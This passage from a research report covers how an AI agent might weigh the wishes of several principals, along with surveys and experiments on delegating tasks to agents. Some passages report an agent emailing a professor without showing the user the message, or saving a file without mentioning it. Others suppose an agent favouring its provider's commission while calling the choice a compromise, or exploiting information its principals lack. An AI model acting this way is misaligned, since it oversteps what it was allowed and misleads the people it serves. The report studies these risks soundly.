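Charging people money is another way to discourage lying. Suppose the scores are in pounds and anyone whose report changes the result must pay for the loss to others. Ben could still lie to move the booking to Sunday, but he would gain only 3 pounds and pay 5 for Ana's loss. But willingness to pay depends on wealth, so if Ben is rich and Ana is poor, his mild preferences will appear stronger than her urgent ones.

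### Harsanyi's case for adding up

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum in 1955. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) presents it with very little mathematics. The argument assumes that each person, and whoever decides for the group, judges risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto principle. Under this principle, a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

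Suppose Ana and Ben could each win a prize, and the agent can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, both win on heads and neither wins on tails. In the second, Ana wins on heads and Ben wins on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of a prize either way, so neither prefers one toss to the other, and by the Pareto principle the agent can't prefer one either. If the agent scores "no prizes" as 0, it must then score "both prizes" as the sum of its scores for Ana's prize alone and Ben's prize alone.

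The weights depend on how good the agent thinks Ana's prize alone is compared with Ben's prize alone. The theorem doesn't settle that comparison, but it does show that anyone who accepts the assumptions must be using some weights, whether or not they have thought about them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but several later authors have proved the theorem in other ways.

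Many people would reject the step with the two coins, because the first toss leaves Ana and Ben equal whatever happens, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. Tossing a coin for a single prize seems fairer than handing it to one person outright, but a sum rule ranks the two options equally if the prize is worth the same to both people. The sum leaves out procedural fairness unless people's scores include how much they care about it.

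Amartya Sen questioned whether utility in Harsanyi's theorem measures well-being. It describes how people rank gambles, which need not be the same as how well off they are. Suppose Ana's and Ben's scores measure well-being and their utility is its square root, which would make them cautious about gambles. Their utilities then sum to 4.58, 4.65 and 4.47, and the agent books Saturday afternoon. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but think the theorem still matters, because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by disputing that well-being has a precise scale of its own that utility could fail to match.

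Differences in patience cause a more practical problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent balancing play and work. Play is worth 0.5 a day, but each day of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3 a day, and each day of delay reduces its value by a tenth. Working every day from the start is worth 3.00 in total, while playing today and working every day after that is worth 3.20, so the agent plays today. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation and puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is worth 1.00 in total, less than either of the other plans.

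Pitis's example is one person with mixed motives, but the same can happen to an agent with one patient and one impatient principal. No rule based only on the present situation can avoid this in general, so the agent has to remember whose wishes it has already served.

### Principals who believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what happens when they don't. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them, and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

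Alice and Bob both prefer the second policy, but a robot that gave them fixed weights would never follow it. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that any agent following such a policy must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent has since observed. Principals whose predictions come true therefore gain influence. If everyone's beliefs agree, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

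Suppose Ana is 90% sure that the local football team will win on Friday, and Ben is 90% sure that it will lose. The agent starts by giving them equal weight. If the team wins, Ana's weight becomes 0.9 and Ben's becomes 0.1, so the agent books Saturday morning. If the team loses, the weights are reversed and the agent books Sunday. Ana expects a value of 9.5 from this arrangement, and Ben expects 4.7. Both would choose it over a guaranteed Saturday afternoon, which is worth 7 to Ana and 4 to Ben.

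Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, explain why one might object to letting a football match decide who works on Sunday. Both people can gain from a trade based on different tastes, since tastes can't be wrong, but if they trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They would therefore count such a deal as an improvement only if some shared belief could make it attractive to everyone. Ana and Ben's deal fails this test, because Ana gains only if the chance of a win is above 40% and Ben gains only if it is below a third. Mongin (2016), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, similarly argues that agreement on a choice should carry less weight when people have incompatible reasons for it.

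The reply is that Ana and Ben are adults who may bet if they want to. Critch and Russell assume that principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so nobody is exploiting a misunderstanding. That assumption is much less plausible once the agent knows more than its principals do. If it has read that the team's best striker is injured, settling the bet without telling them would favour Ben at Ana's expense. Pitis argues more generally that settling bets gives the group worse results when the agent is better informed than its principals, and suggests trying to bring their beliefs together first.

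*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) avoids such bets by applying the Pareto principle only to choices on which people's beliefs agree. The group's utility function is then a weighted combination of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted combination of their probabilities.

None of these results determines the starting weights. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that serving one principal and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal. He lists the principals' fallbacks and their incentive to exaggerate them among the unsolved problems.

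### Several principals supervising one agent

So far, the agent has faithfully applied the rule it was given. Economists who study common agency, in which several principals share one agent, also ask what happens when the principals have to make sure the agent complies. Each principal can lobby it privately. Lobbying a software agent could mean sending Ben's request five times or wording it as an emergency. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour whoever sounds most assertive.

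Supervision also suffers, because checking the agent benefits everyone but takes time only from the person who does it. Suppose reading the agent's log takes 2 pounds' worth of Ana's or Ben's time and saves each of them 1.50 pounds on average by catching mistakes. One reading would save them 3 pounds in total, but neither will do it alone. If it saved each of them 2.50 pounds, both might read the same log and waste 2 pounds' worth of time.

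Conflicting orders can also give an agent more freedom. When Congress and the White House push an American government agency towards different goals, the agency can side with each in turn and become less accountable to both. This matters even if a software agent has no ambitions of its own, because its provider could use the same freedom. An agent that favoured the slot that paid its provider the highest booking commission could defend any choice as a compromise between Ana and Ben.

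Principals can reduce these problems by electing one of themselves to supervise the agent for the group. This works best when that person wants roughly what the group wants, which is hard to arrange when there are only two principals.

### Alternatives to adding up

Under an **authority order**, the agent follows the most senior person and considers others only where that person has no preference. If Ben is in charge, he gets Sunday. Neither he nor Ana can gain by exaggerating, which is the exception for dictators in Gibbard's theorem. But the rule ignores how much each person gains or loses. Ben gains 1 point by moving from Saturday afternoon to Sunday, and Ana loses 2.

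Fan and colleagues soften this by making only the senior person's core goals binding and weighing everyone's other wishes by rank. If Ben's one core goal is to avoid Saturday mornings, the agent drops that slot but can still book Saturday afternoon. Ben then has a reason to exaggerate again, because he can call everything a core goal. An employer can at least set limits in advance on what each rank may decide, but friends and flatmates usually have no ranks. Yang and colleagues found that leading models often failed to follow even a clear order of priority when instructions conflicted.

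**Turn-taking.** Ana could choose one week and Ben the next. Alternating between Saturday morning and Sunday gives Ana an average of 7.5 a week and Ben 3.5, the same total as Saturday afternoon every week. Nobody has to report any scores. However, Ana's turn could fall in a week when she hardly cares and Ben has a wedding to go to on the Sunday.

They can solve that by swapping turns. If Ben claims this choice because the wedding matters to him, he has to give up a later one, a sacrifice much like the bookings in Fickinger and colleagues' remedy. Swaps don't help with a decision that comes only once, such as whether to sell the stall.

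**Consent or veto.** The agent could act only when everyone agrees. If Ana's fallback is worth 5 and Ben's is worth 3, Saturday afternoon is the only slot that both prefer to their fallbacks. Requiring agreement protects people from being outweighed and matches the agency-law rule that someone acting for both sides needs the consent of both.

Vetoes favour people who lose little by waiting. If Ben claims his fallback is worth 4.5, only Sunday still appears to satisfy him, and he may get his favourite slot or no stall at all. A default that neither of them likes, such as a slot drawn by lot, would make this bluff riskier. A group can also limit the veto to matters that belong to one person, such as whether the agent may mention Ben's health. Even limited vetoes can conflict with what everyone prefers. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can guarantee at least two people the final say over some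 private matter and also follow every unanimous preference, whatever people want.

**A separate agent for each person.** Ana and Ben could each have an agent and let the two negotiate, so neither agent would have divided loyalties. Critch expects people to fall back on this if they can't agree on how to share an agent, and worries about "domestic disputes between domestic robots". Negotiation takes time and can end in deadlock. The result may also depend on whose agent is better. If Ana gets Saturday morning instead of Saturday afternoon because her agent is better, Ben loses 2 points.

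Giving both sides the same model would narrow the gap between them, but the side with the better fallback would still have that advantage. Critch and Russell expected that a well-designed shared system, such as an office assistant that a whole team controls, could attract people away from individual ones.

Fan and colleagues' software combines the two approaches. It gives each user a separate worker that can access only that user's private information, while a central mediator sets the weights. Ben's worker could handle his hospital appointments without revealing them to Ana's worker. The mediator would still rely on whoever assigned the ranks to decide how much Ben's Saturday mornings should count relative to Ana's.

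## What people say in surveys about handing tasks to agents

Most people who answer survey questions about AI agents have never used one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of Americans surveyed in February 2026 named agents as the kind of AI that first came to mind. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) found that 1% of respondents had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without following fixed rules. Most of them then described an ordinary service, such as overdraft protection.

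Surveys about agents mostly record what people expect to want. They can help identify which tasks people would rather do themselves and what conditions they would set, but they can't show whether people would stick to those conditions.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before to imagine AI doing everyday tasks. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one from every area, picked at random. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

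| Area of life | Two of its five tasks | Average automation wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language; making flashcards | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; adjusting the heating | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions; budgeting | 2.07 |
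| Work | Reviewing job applicants; preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Explaining symptoms; planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories; editing videos | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

People disagreed most visibly about personal finance, where 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". Each share was among the three highest for that answer across the nine areas.

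The communication scenarios were drafting, translating, summarising, scheduling and dealing with customer service, so a respondent could want AI to write the whole message and still expect to press "send". The high score for communication therefore needn't conflict with the reaction of the Virginia Tech students who lost trust in an agent that sent an email they hadn't seen. Many of the other scenarios, such as making a packing list, involve no action that affects anyone else. Each scenario drew only about 58 answers, too few for the researchers to compare one task with another.

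Their respondents were also keener on AI than most people. About 54% used language models at least once a day, and 62% had a positive view of AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) used a probability sample, in which every household has a known chance of selection. In November 2025, 21% of respondents in that sample used AI daily in their personal lives and 38% never did. Among the daily users, 80% had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of those who never used it, so the averages in the table would probably be lower for the whole population. The ranking is more reliable because the same people rated all nine areas.

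### What goes with wanting more automation

Wheeler and colleagues estimated how strongly several factors were each associated with wanting more automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent had the strongest association. People who trusted it "a lot" wanted almost one point more automation on the five-point scale than those who trusted it "a little". People also wanted more automation if they liked the idea of AI taking the lead, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less. A person's general attitude to AI made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors.

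The result for trust is partly circular. Each person rated their trust and their wish for automation within a few minutes, and someone who wants an agent to book their flights will naturally say they trust it to. The survey can't show that raising people's trust would make them delegate more. It also can't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated, because the agents were imaginary and had no track record to compare it with.

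Privacy concern had almost no separate effect. Even at the edge of the 95% confidence interval, going from unconcerned to extremely concerned would lower the automation score by less than 0.15 points. This is surprising, since Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that majorities expect AI to put their personal information at risk.

The adjustment may explain much of it. Wheeler and colleagues in effect compared people who trusted the agent equally and were considering the same area of life. Someone who fears that an agent will leak their bank details presumably trusts it less, so holding trust constant removes part of the effect of that fear. The estimate also excludes differences between areas, which were large. Concern averaged 3.32 out of 5 for both mental health and personal finance, but 2.34 for learning.

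Even before any adjustment, though, the areas that worried people most weren't always the ones they wanted to handle themselves. They were as concerned about privacy in finance as in mental health, yet wanted considerably more automation in finance. Creative work raised little concern, but people still wanted to do much of it themselves. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that privacy is one of several considerations and doesn't by itself rule out automation.

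### Whether the agent works for its user

The same questionnaire asked how far the agent would serve its provider's business goals rather than the user's needs. Wheeler and colleagues left this question out of their main analysis and do not report the answers, so the best survey figures on this point come from companies.

Chain Store Age's *Survey* reports that the advertising agency Horizon Media found 76% of consumers thought AI shopping agents should work for them, while 27% believed they did. Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* reports that 75% of people in a survey by the marketing company Quad would trust an agent less if money from brands influenced its recommendations. The 27% figure is more informative than the 75%, because most people could be expected to say they would trust such an agent less.

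In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults more broadly whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. Only 5% believed they did, while 47% believed they did not, up from 37% a year earlier. Another 46% said they didn't know enough to answer.

People may be reluctant to pay for an agent funded only by its users. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much each automated task would be worth as a monthly subscription. The median answer was $5, and 30.5% of answers were zero. An agent that handled many tasks could presumably charge more, but a provider that gave up commissions from sellers might still struggle to replace that income with subscriptions.

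### Approval, undo and human backup

The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs an international survey called Global Dialogues. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* summarises the sixth round, which had "more than a thousand participants". The organisation asked them how AI should behave in high-stakes settings such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics. Around eight in ten preferred a system that asks before acting, even if it works more slowly.

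This result is more useful because the survey mentioned the delay people would have to accept in return for control. It doesn't show what they would choose for low-stakes tasks. The survey also found that three-quarters thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes by AI were very important, and that 94% of those who use AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. The summary doesn't explain how the organisation recruited participants or give the exact wording of the questions, so it is hard to know how far these figures generalise.

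Consumer Reports had a stronger sample for its questions about agents, with NORC interviewing 4,073 American adults from its probability panel in September and October 2025. Respondents were asked about five things an agent might do "without needing your approval each time". Of these respondents, 56% were uncomfortable with an agent switching them to cheaper insurance or credit, 64% with it buying routine products, and 74% with it applying for a loan or credit card.

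Consumer Reports then asked people which safeguards from a list would make them more comfortable, and let them choose as many as they liked. Of those surveyed, 47% chose being able to reach a human who could override the agent, 45% approving each action, 44% full reimbursement for mistakes and 43% an easy way to undo actions. About as many people chose approval, which prevents mistakes, as chose undo, which repairs them. A quarter said nothing would make them comfortable.

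People ask for control much less often when they answer in their own words than when they choose from a list. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted at least some automation to describe how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, 66.2% included a request for help or guidance, and some included both. Only 8.8% explicitly mentioned keeping the right to review, approve or override. For example, one person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

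Wheeler and colleagues see a preference for what they call bounded autonomy, in which AI does much of the work and people keep control of important decisions. The 8.8% figure supports this only weakly. Some people may have taken approval for granted, and some requests, such as a recipe, don't need it. But others may want an approval step only when a pollster suggests it. If so, the figures from questions that list options overstate how much they would miss it.

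People also distinguish between tasks when the question mentions human review. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. When the task was translating for patients, 26% accepted AI on its own and another 52% accepted it with a human making the final review. For insurance claim decisions, only 5% accepted AI on its own, and 46% wanted it to play no part.

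An AI that decides insurance claims works for the insurer, so the patient is a counterparty and not its principal. The same is true of many other decisions that people don't want to leave to AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision unsupervised on matters such as hiring, loans and parole. People might be more comfortable with an AI that works for them. A June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,126 Americans allows a rough comparison. It found that 28% would let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase for them without oversight, and 25% would let it decide whether they got a mortgage or loan. The gap is within the margin of error, although the two tasks also differ in ways other than whom the AI serves.

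Openness also varies with income. Yam and colleagues found that 86% of upper-income Americans were open to AI handling prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. A similar gap in openness to personal agents could leave poorer people negotiating with other people's agents without one of their own.

### How wording and sponsors shape the results

Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, report that 74% of consumers would rather rely on a personal AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries for the study in January 2026. In November the fraud-prevention company SEON published a survey of 2,026 American adults in which half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace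 AI agents but fear money risk*).

The two surveys covered different populations, but the same person could consistently give both answers. A best friend may be bad at shopping, so someone can prefer the agent without trusting it much, while SEON's question brings to mind the risk of losing money. If both results held in one population, at least 24% of it would trust an agent more than their best friend and still be uncomfortable about the card (74 + 50 − 100).

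Accenture's more specific questions produced much lower figures. While 74% would let an agent carry out instructions such as organising a return, 32% would let it choose a purchase within set limits and would check the choice themselves before paying. Only 9% would let it complete purchases on its own.

In other surveys of Americans, the results vary widely with the question asked. ConsumerAffairs (2026), Gartner (2026) and YouGov have published figures between 11% and 69% for questions that sound similar.

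| What people considered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI buy something without approving that transaction | 69% would allow it | ConsumerAffairs |
| How likely they were to let an agent shop for them | 42% very or somewhat likely | YouGov |
| How much freedom to give an AI that shops for them | 56% would not let it shop; 24% would approve every transaction | YouGov |
| Comfort with AI placing orders for them (2025) | 14% comfortable | YouGov |
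| Letting AI make the purchase decision | 11% at most, for products such as household supplies | Gartner |

The same survey answers can support opposite headlines. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* describes a survey of 1,072 American shoppers in which 8% were fully comfortable with AI completing purchases and 20% were not comfortable at all. A reporter could truthfully write that about four in five are open to the idea or that more than nine in ten have reservations.

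Definitions cause similar confusion. Bacudo reports that 68% of Americans use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 8% use agentic AI, based on a survey of 7,675 adults. The figures most likely differ because many of SEON's respondents counted ordinary chatbots as agents.

Sponsors can influence results by choosing what to ask. SEON, which sells fraud protection, asked about cards and scammers. Chain Store Age reports that Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, found that 55% of consumers were uncomfortable with agents making purchases. Accenture, which advises brands on AI, urges them in its report to act now. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that most consumers would let agents buy for them "if the right guardrails are in place", a condition that presupposes the protection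 works.

Consumer Reports found this discomfort too, so it isn't just a product of the questions fraud companies ask. Both kinds of sponsor also found that few people would put the responsibility on the customer. Only 6% of Consumer Reports' respondents thought customers should bear most of the responsibility for harm from a financial decision they hadn't specifically approved. Among SEON's respondents who had an opinion, 14% would hold themselves responsible for a fraudulent transaction by their agent, and 65% would hold the company behind the agent responsible.

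Changing one detail within a survey gives the clearest evidence of how wording affects answers. Retail Dive reports that 42% of American millennials would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return the purchases within seven days, compared with about a third without the right of return. The sponsor and the product were the same, so the difference of roughly nine points is a fair estimate of how much the right of return adds to stated willingness.

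### Trust before and after use

People who use AI a lot are far more willing to delegate to it. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of those who used AI at least daily would let it negotiate a major purchase unsupervised, compared with 8% of those who never used it. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether using AI made people trust it or whether people who already trusted it were more likely to start using it.

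People who use AI more don't always become more optimistic about it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use AI in NORC's survey, but Yam and colleagues found that the share of that age group who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026.

The people in these surveys faced no consequences for their answers. Someone who tells a pollster that they want to approve every purchase may be tapping "approve" without reading by the tenth request. Learning what people do in practice takes experiments in which they hand over a task, or records from agents already in use.

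## Experiments on when people hand over a task

The first experiments on handing decisions to machines used simple forecasting algorithms. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people turned away from a forecasting algorithm once they had seen it err, and named this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people changed their estimates more in response to advice if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and called this algorithm appreciation. The findings can both be true, though for a while they seemed contradictory, because the experiments differed. People in the 2015 experiments often had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Those in the 2019 experiments were taking advice, so they kept the final decision, and most hadn't seen the algorithm err.

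### Distrust or a wish for control

Someone who won't let an AI decide may distrust the machine, or may not want to give up the decision to anyone. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, separated these explanations by asking the same people how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, both with money at stake for participants. People used both agents too little, even after learning that the agents performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of machines were the main obstacle.

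Overconfidence could produce the same pattern, since people who overrate their own forecasts will turn down any agent. But Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, measured how much people value making a choice when it brings them no other benefit. A majority valued it, which suggests that control matters in its own right. A substantial minority preferred not to choose, and they may find agents especially attractive.

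People will also give up some control if they get enough in return. In an experiment by Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, people weighed control against the benefits of automated decisions, and the balance depended on the context. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts slightly. A provider may therefore persuade more people by letting them adjust what its agent does than by publishing the agent's success rate.

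### Acting without asking

The Virginia Tech students who used OpenClaw for five tasks trusted it least when it emailed a professor without showing them the message. This was also when they most wanted it to ask first. It was the only task in which the agent did something that nobody could undo and that another person would see.

Pochampally and colleagues distinguish delegation regret from two older ideas: trust violations, which follow a wrong or harmful result, and automation surprise, a term from aircraft cockpit research for confusion about what a machine did or why. Delegation regret can occur without either. In a milder case, students asked for a two-day schedule and the agent also saved it as a file. Eight of the 20 students were surprised, and one complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file.

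Twenty computer science students can't represent everyone who uses an agent. The small sample matters less for comparing the tasks, because each student did all five and the differences were large. The students' wish to approve the agent's work was clearly stronger for the email than for any other task, and their trust was clearly lower for the email than for three of the other four.

The design of the tasks is a bigger problem. Everyone did them in the same order, with the email second. The email was also irreversible and visible to a professor whose opinion might matter to the student. Separating the effects of irreversibility and visibility would take tasks such as permanently deleting a private file or adding a removable entry to a shared calendar. Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies the two features independently.

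The researchers also inferred regret from students' comments and ratings rather than asking about it directly. They used a version of OpenClaw that sent emails without a preview. Agents that stop for approval, as Muse and dots do, might provoke much less of this reaction.

*When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026), by researchers in Greece and Britain, reports an experiment that kept the tasks alike and changed only how much the agent did. 72 adults each completed three short shopping tasks with a chat assistant, without spending real money. In some tasks the assistant only made recommendations. In others it put the product in the basket, chose the delivery option and applied any coupon, all of which the shopper could undo.

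When the assistant acted, people finished about 26 seconds sooner on tasks that otherwise took about three minutes. But they trusted it less, felt less in control and were more uneasy, and the odds that they would override one of its choices roughly tripled. The assistant lost trust by acting even though its actions, unlike the email, were reversible and not seen by outsiders.

Half the participants saw a short preview of what the assistant would do and why. These participants no longer lost trust or their sense of control when the assistant acted, and they trusted it more when it acted than when it only made recommendations. They still felt more uneasy when it acted, and they overrode it about as often as people who saw no preview. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the basket a third of a second sooner after the assistant changed it.

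An override may correct a mistake or reflect a change of mind. The experiment didn't separate the two, so it can't show whether the assistant deserved the extra trust. The effect sizes are also uncertain, because one reported average is 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5.

### Plans that look right

Previewing an agent's plan can reassure people without helping them catch mistakes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The agent's original plan was flawed for three tasks and sound for the other three. The study split participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plan and whether they could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried it out. Before the agent started carrying out the plan, participants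 answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan (fully automatic group) | Correct result, fully automatic | Correct result, user involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
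| Setting and changing alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Booking return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People in the fully automatic group trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the sound plans 87% of the time, so their trust was almost unrelated to the quality of the plan. The flawed plans were laid out in tidy, numbered steps like the sound ones and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

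Some of the flaws were hard to see without knowing how the software worked. The currency plan put both exchanges in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would look fine to anyone who had forgotten it. Someone checking a real agent's plan also needs to know how the agent will turn each sentence into an action.

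Getting involved did not make people better at judging which plans or results to trust. Editing fixed the currency plan for a few people but damaged some of the sound plans. Stepping in while the agent worked helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, though most people still let the wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, the agent produced a correct result 54% of the time on its own and 56% with a user involved in both stages. Involvement also took more mental effort and left people less confident, though some loss of confidence was probably appropriate given how often the agent failed.

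These results make checking look less valuable than it did in the earlier calculation. There, a 2-pound check that caught four errors in five made a task worth delegating even when an error cost 300 pounds. In the trip to Japan, involvement fixed only about one failure in six. At that rate, the same check would reduce the average loss only from 5.50 pounds to 5 pounds.

The experiment by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those in current agents, so its failure rates are out of date, but plausible mistakes may still be as hard to spot. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but people who seldom find one have less reason to keep looking. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at telling correct results from wrong ones.

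### Learning how far to trust an agent

People can also judge an agent by its record. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how they do this in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and analysis. The researchers recruited 240 American adults to spot grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, for a total of 7,200 rounds across the experiment. In every round, the person either answered or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The AI followed a script that made it right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

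Participants revised their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. Suppose someone thinks the AI is 50% accurate, and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen it get two out of four answers right. After one more correct answer, Bayes' rule would raise their estimate to 60% (three out of five), but moving half as far would raise it only to 55%. People who learn this slowly take longer to trust a good agent and to stop trusting a bad one.

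Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. A person who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was 90% accurate would therefore start the grammar task with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who had finished at 50%, even though the AI got 70% of the grammar answers wrong.

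Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh with each task as the rational benchmark, which seems too strict. A real agent that plans trips well probably runs on a capable model, which is some evidence that it can also handle grammar. The experiment does show that people act on these impressions. They delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate, and less when they were confident in their own ability.

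Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people carry over a general view of an agent's competence but decide task by task how much control to keep. This would reconcile the carry-over with the OpenClaw study, where students treated one task very differently from the rest. The trust ratings are consistent with this explanation, as the average varied only from 3.80 to 3.95 out of 5 across the four tasks other than the email.

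In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), experienced quiz players had to decide when to stop delegating to AI agents. The tournament paired 23 players with 16 agents. A moderator read out questions whose clues became easier, and any player or agent could buzz in at any point. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer shut the whole team out of the question, and the team also lost 5 points if the answer came before the question ended. Teams could mute an agent, but it then stayed muted for the rest of the game. An unmuted agent could answer for the team before the players saw what it would say.

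Muting agents generally helped teams across 387 of these delegation decisions. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their agents on, and teams achieved 79% of the largest possible gain. But they muted an agent at the best moment only 9% of the time. They were late in 73% of cases and early in 18%, by almost ten questions on average in a game of twenty. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's teammates immediately asked to mute it.

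The researchers worked out the best moment knowing how each agent would do on every question. The teams didn't know this, and they normally need to see some mistakes before they can conclude that an agent is unreliable, so many of the late decisions may have been sensible at the time. Early decisions were rarer but missed the best moment by more, as one would expect if a few obvious mistakes can put people off an agent that would have helped them later.

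The same players did well when they could see an AI's answer before using it. In another part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two agents and then gave a final answer. About 43% of their first answers were right, compared with about 82% of their final answers. In the published version of the study, Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities, and that AI misled them in 1.5%. But when an agent agreed with a team's own mistake, the team missed a correct suggestion 60.7% of the time.

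These players judged AI answers far better than the people who checked plans in the study by He and colleagues. The players knew the subject and could compare a short answer with the clues. Most people who ask an agent to book a repair or exchange currency have neither advantage.

### Telling an agent what you want

Even a very capable agent can disappoint someone if it doesn't know what they want. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with an extremely long stopover because they didn't think to rule it out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared telling an agent what you want with letting it infer this from your choices. Economists call the wishes people report stated preferences, and those their choices imply revealed preferences.

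In the experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent received the instructions and another received the 13 choices. Both were based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The participants then made 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many each agent had predicted.

| What the agent received | New choices it matched |
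|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

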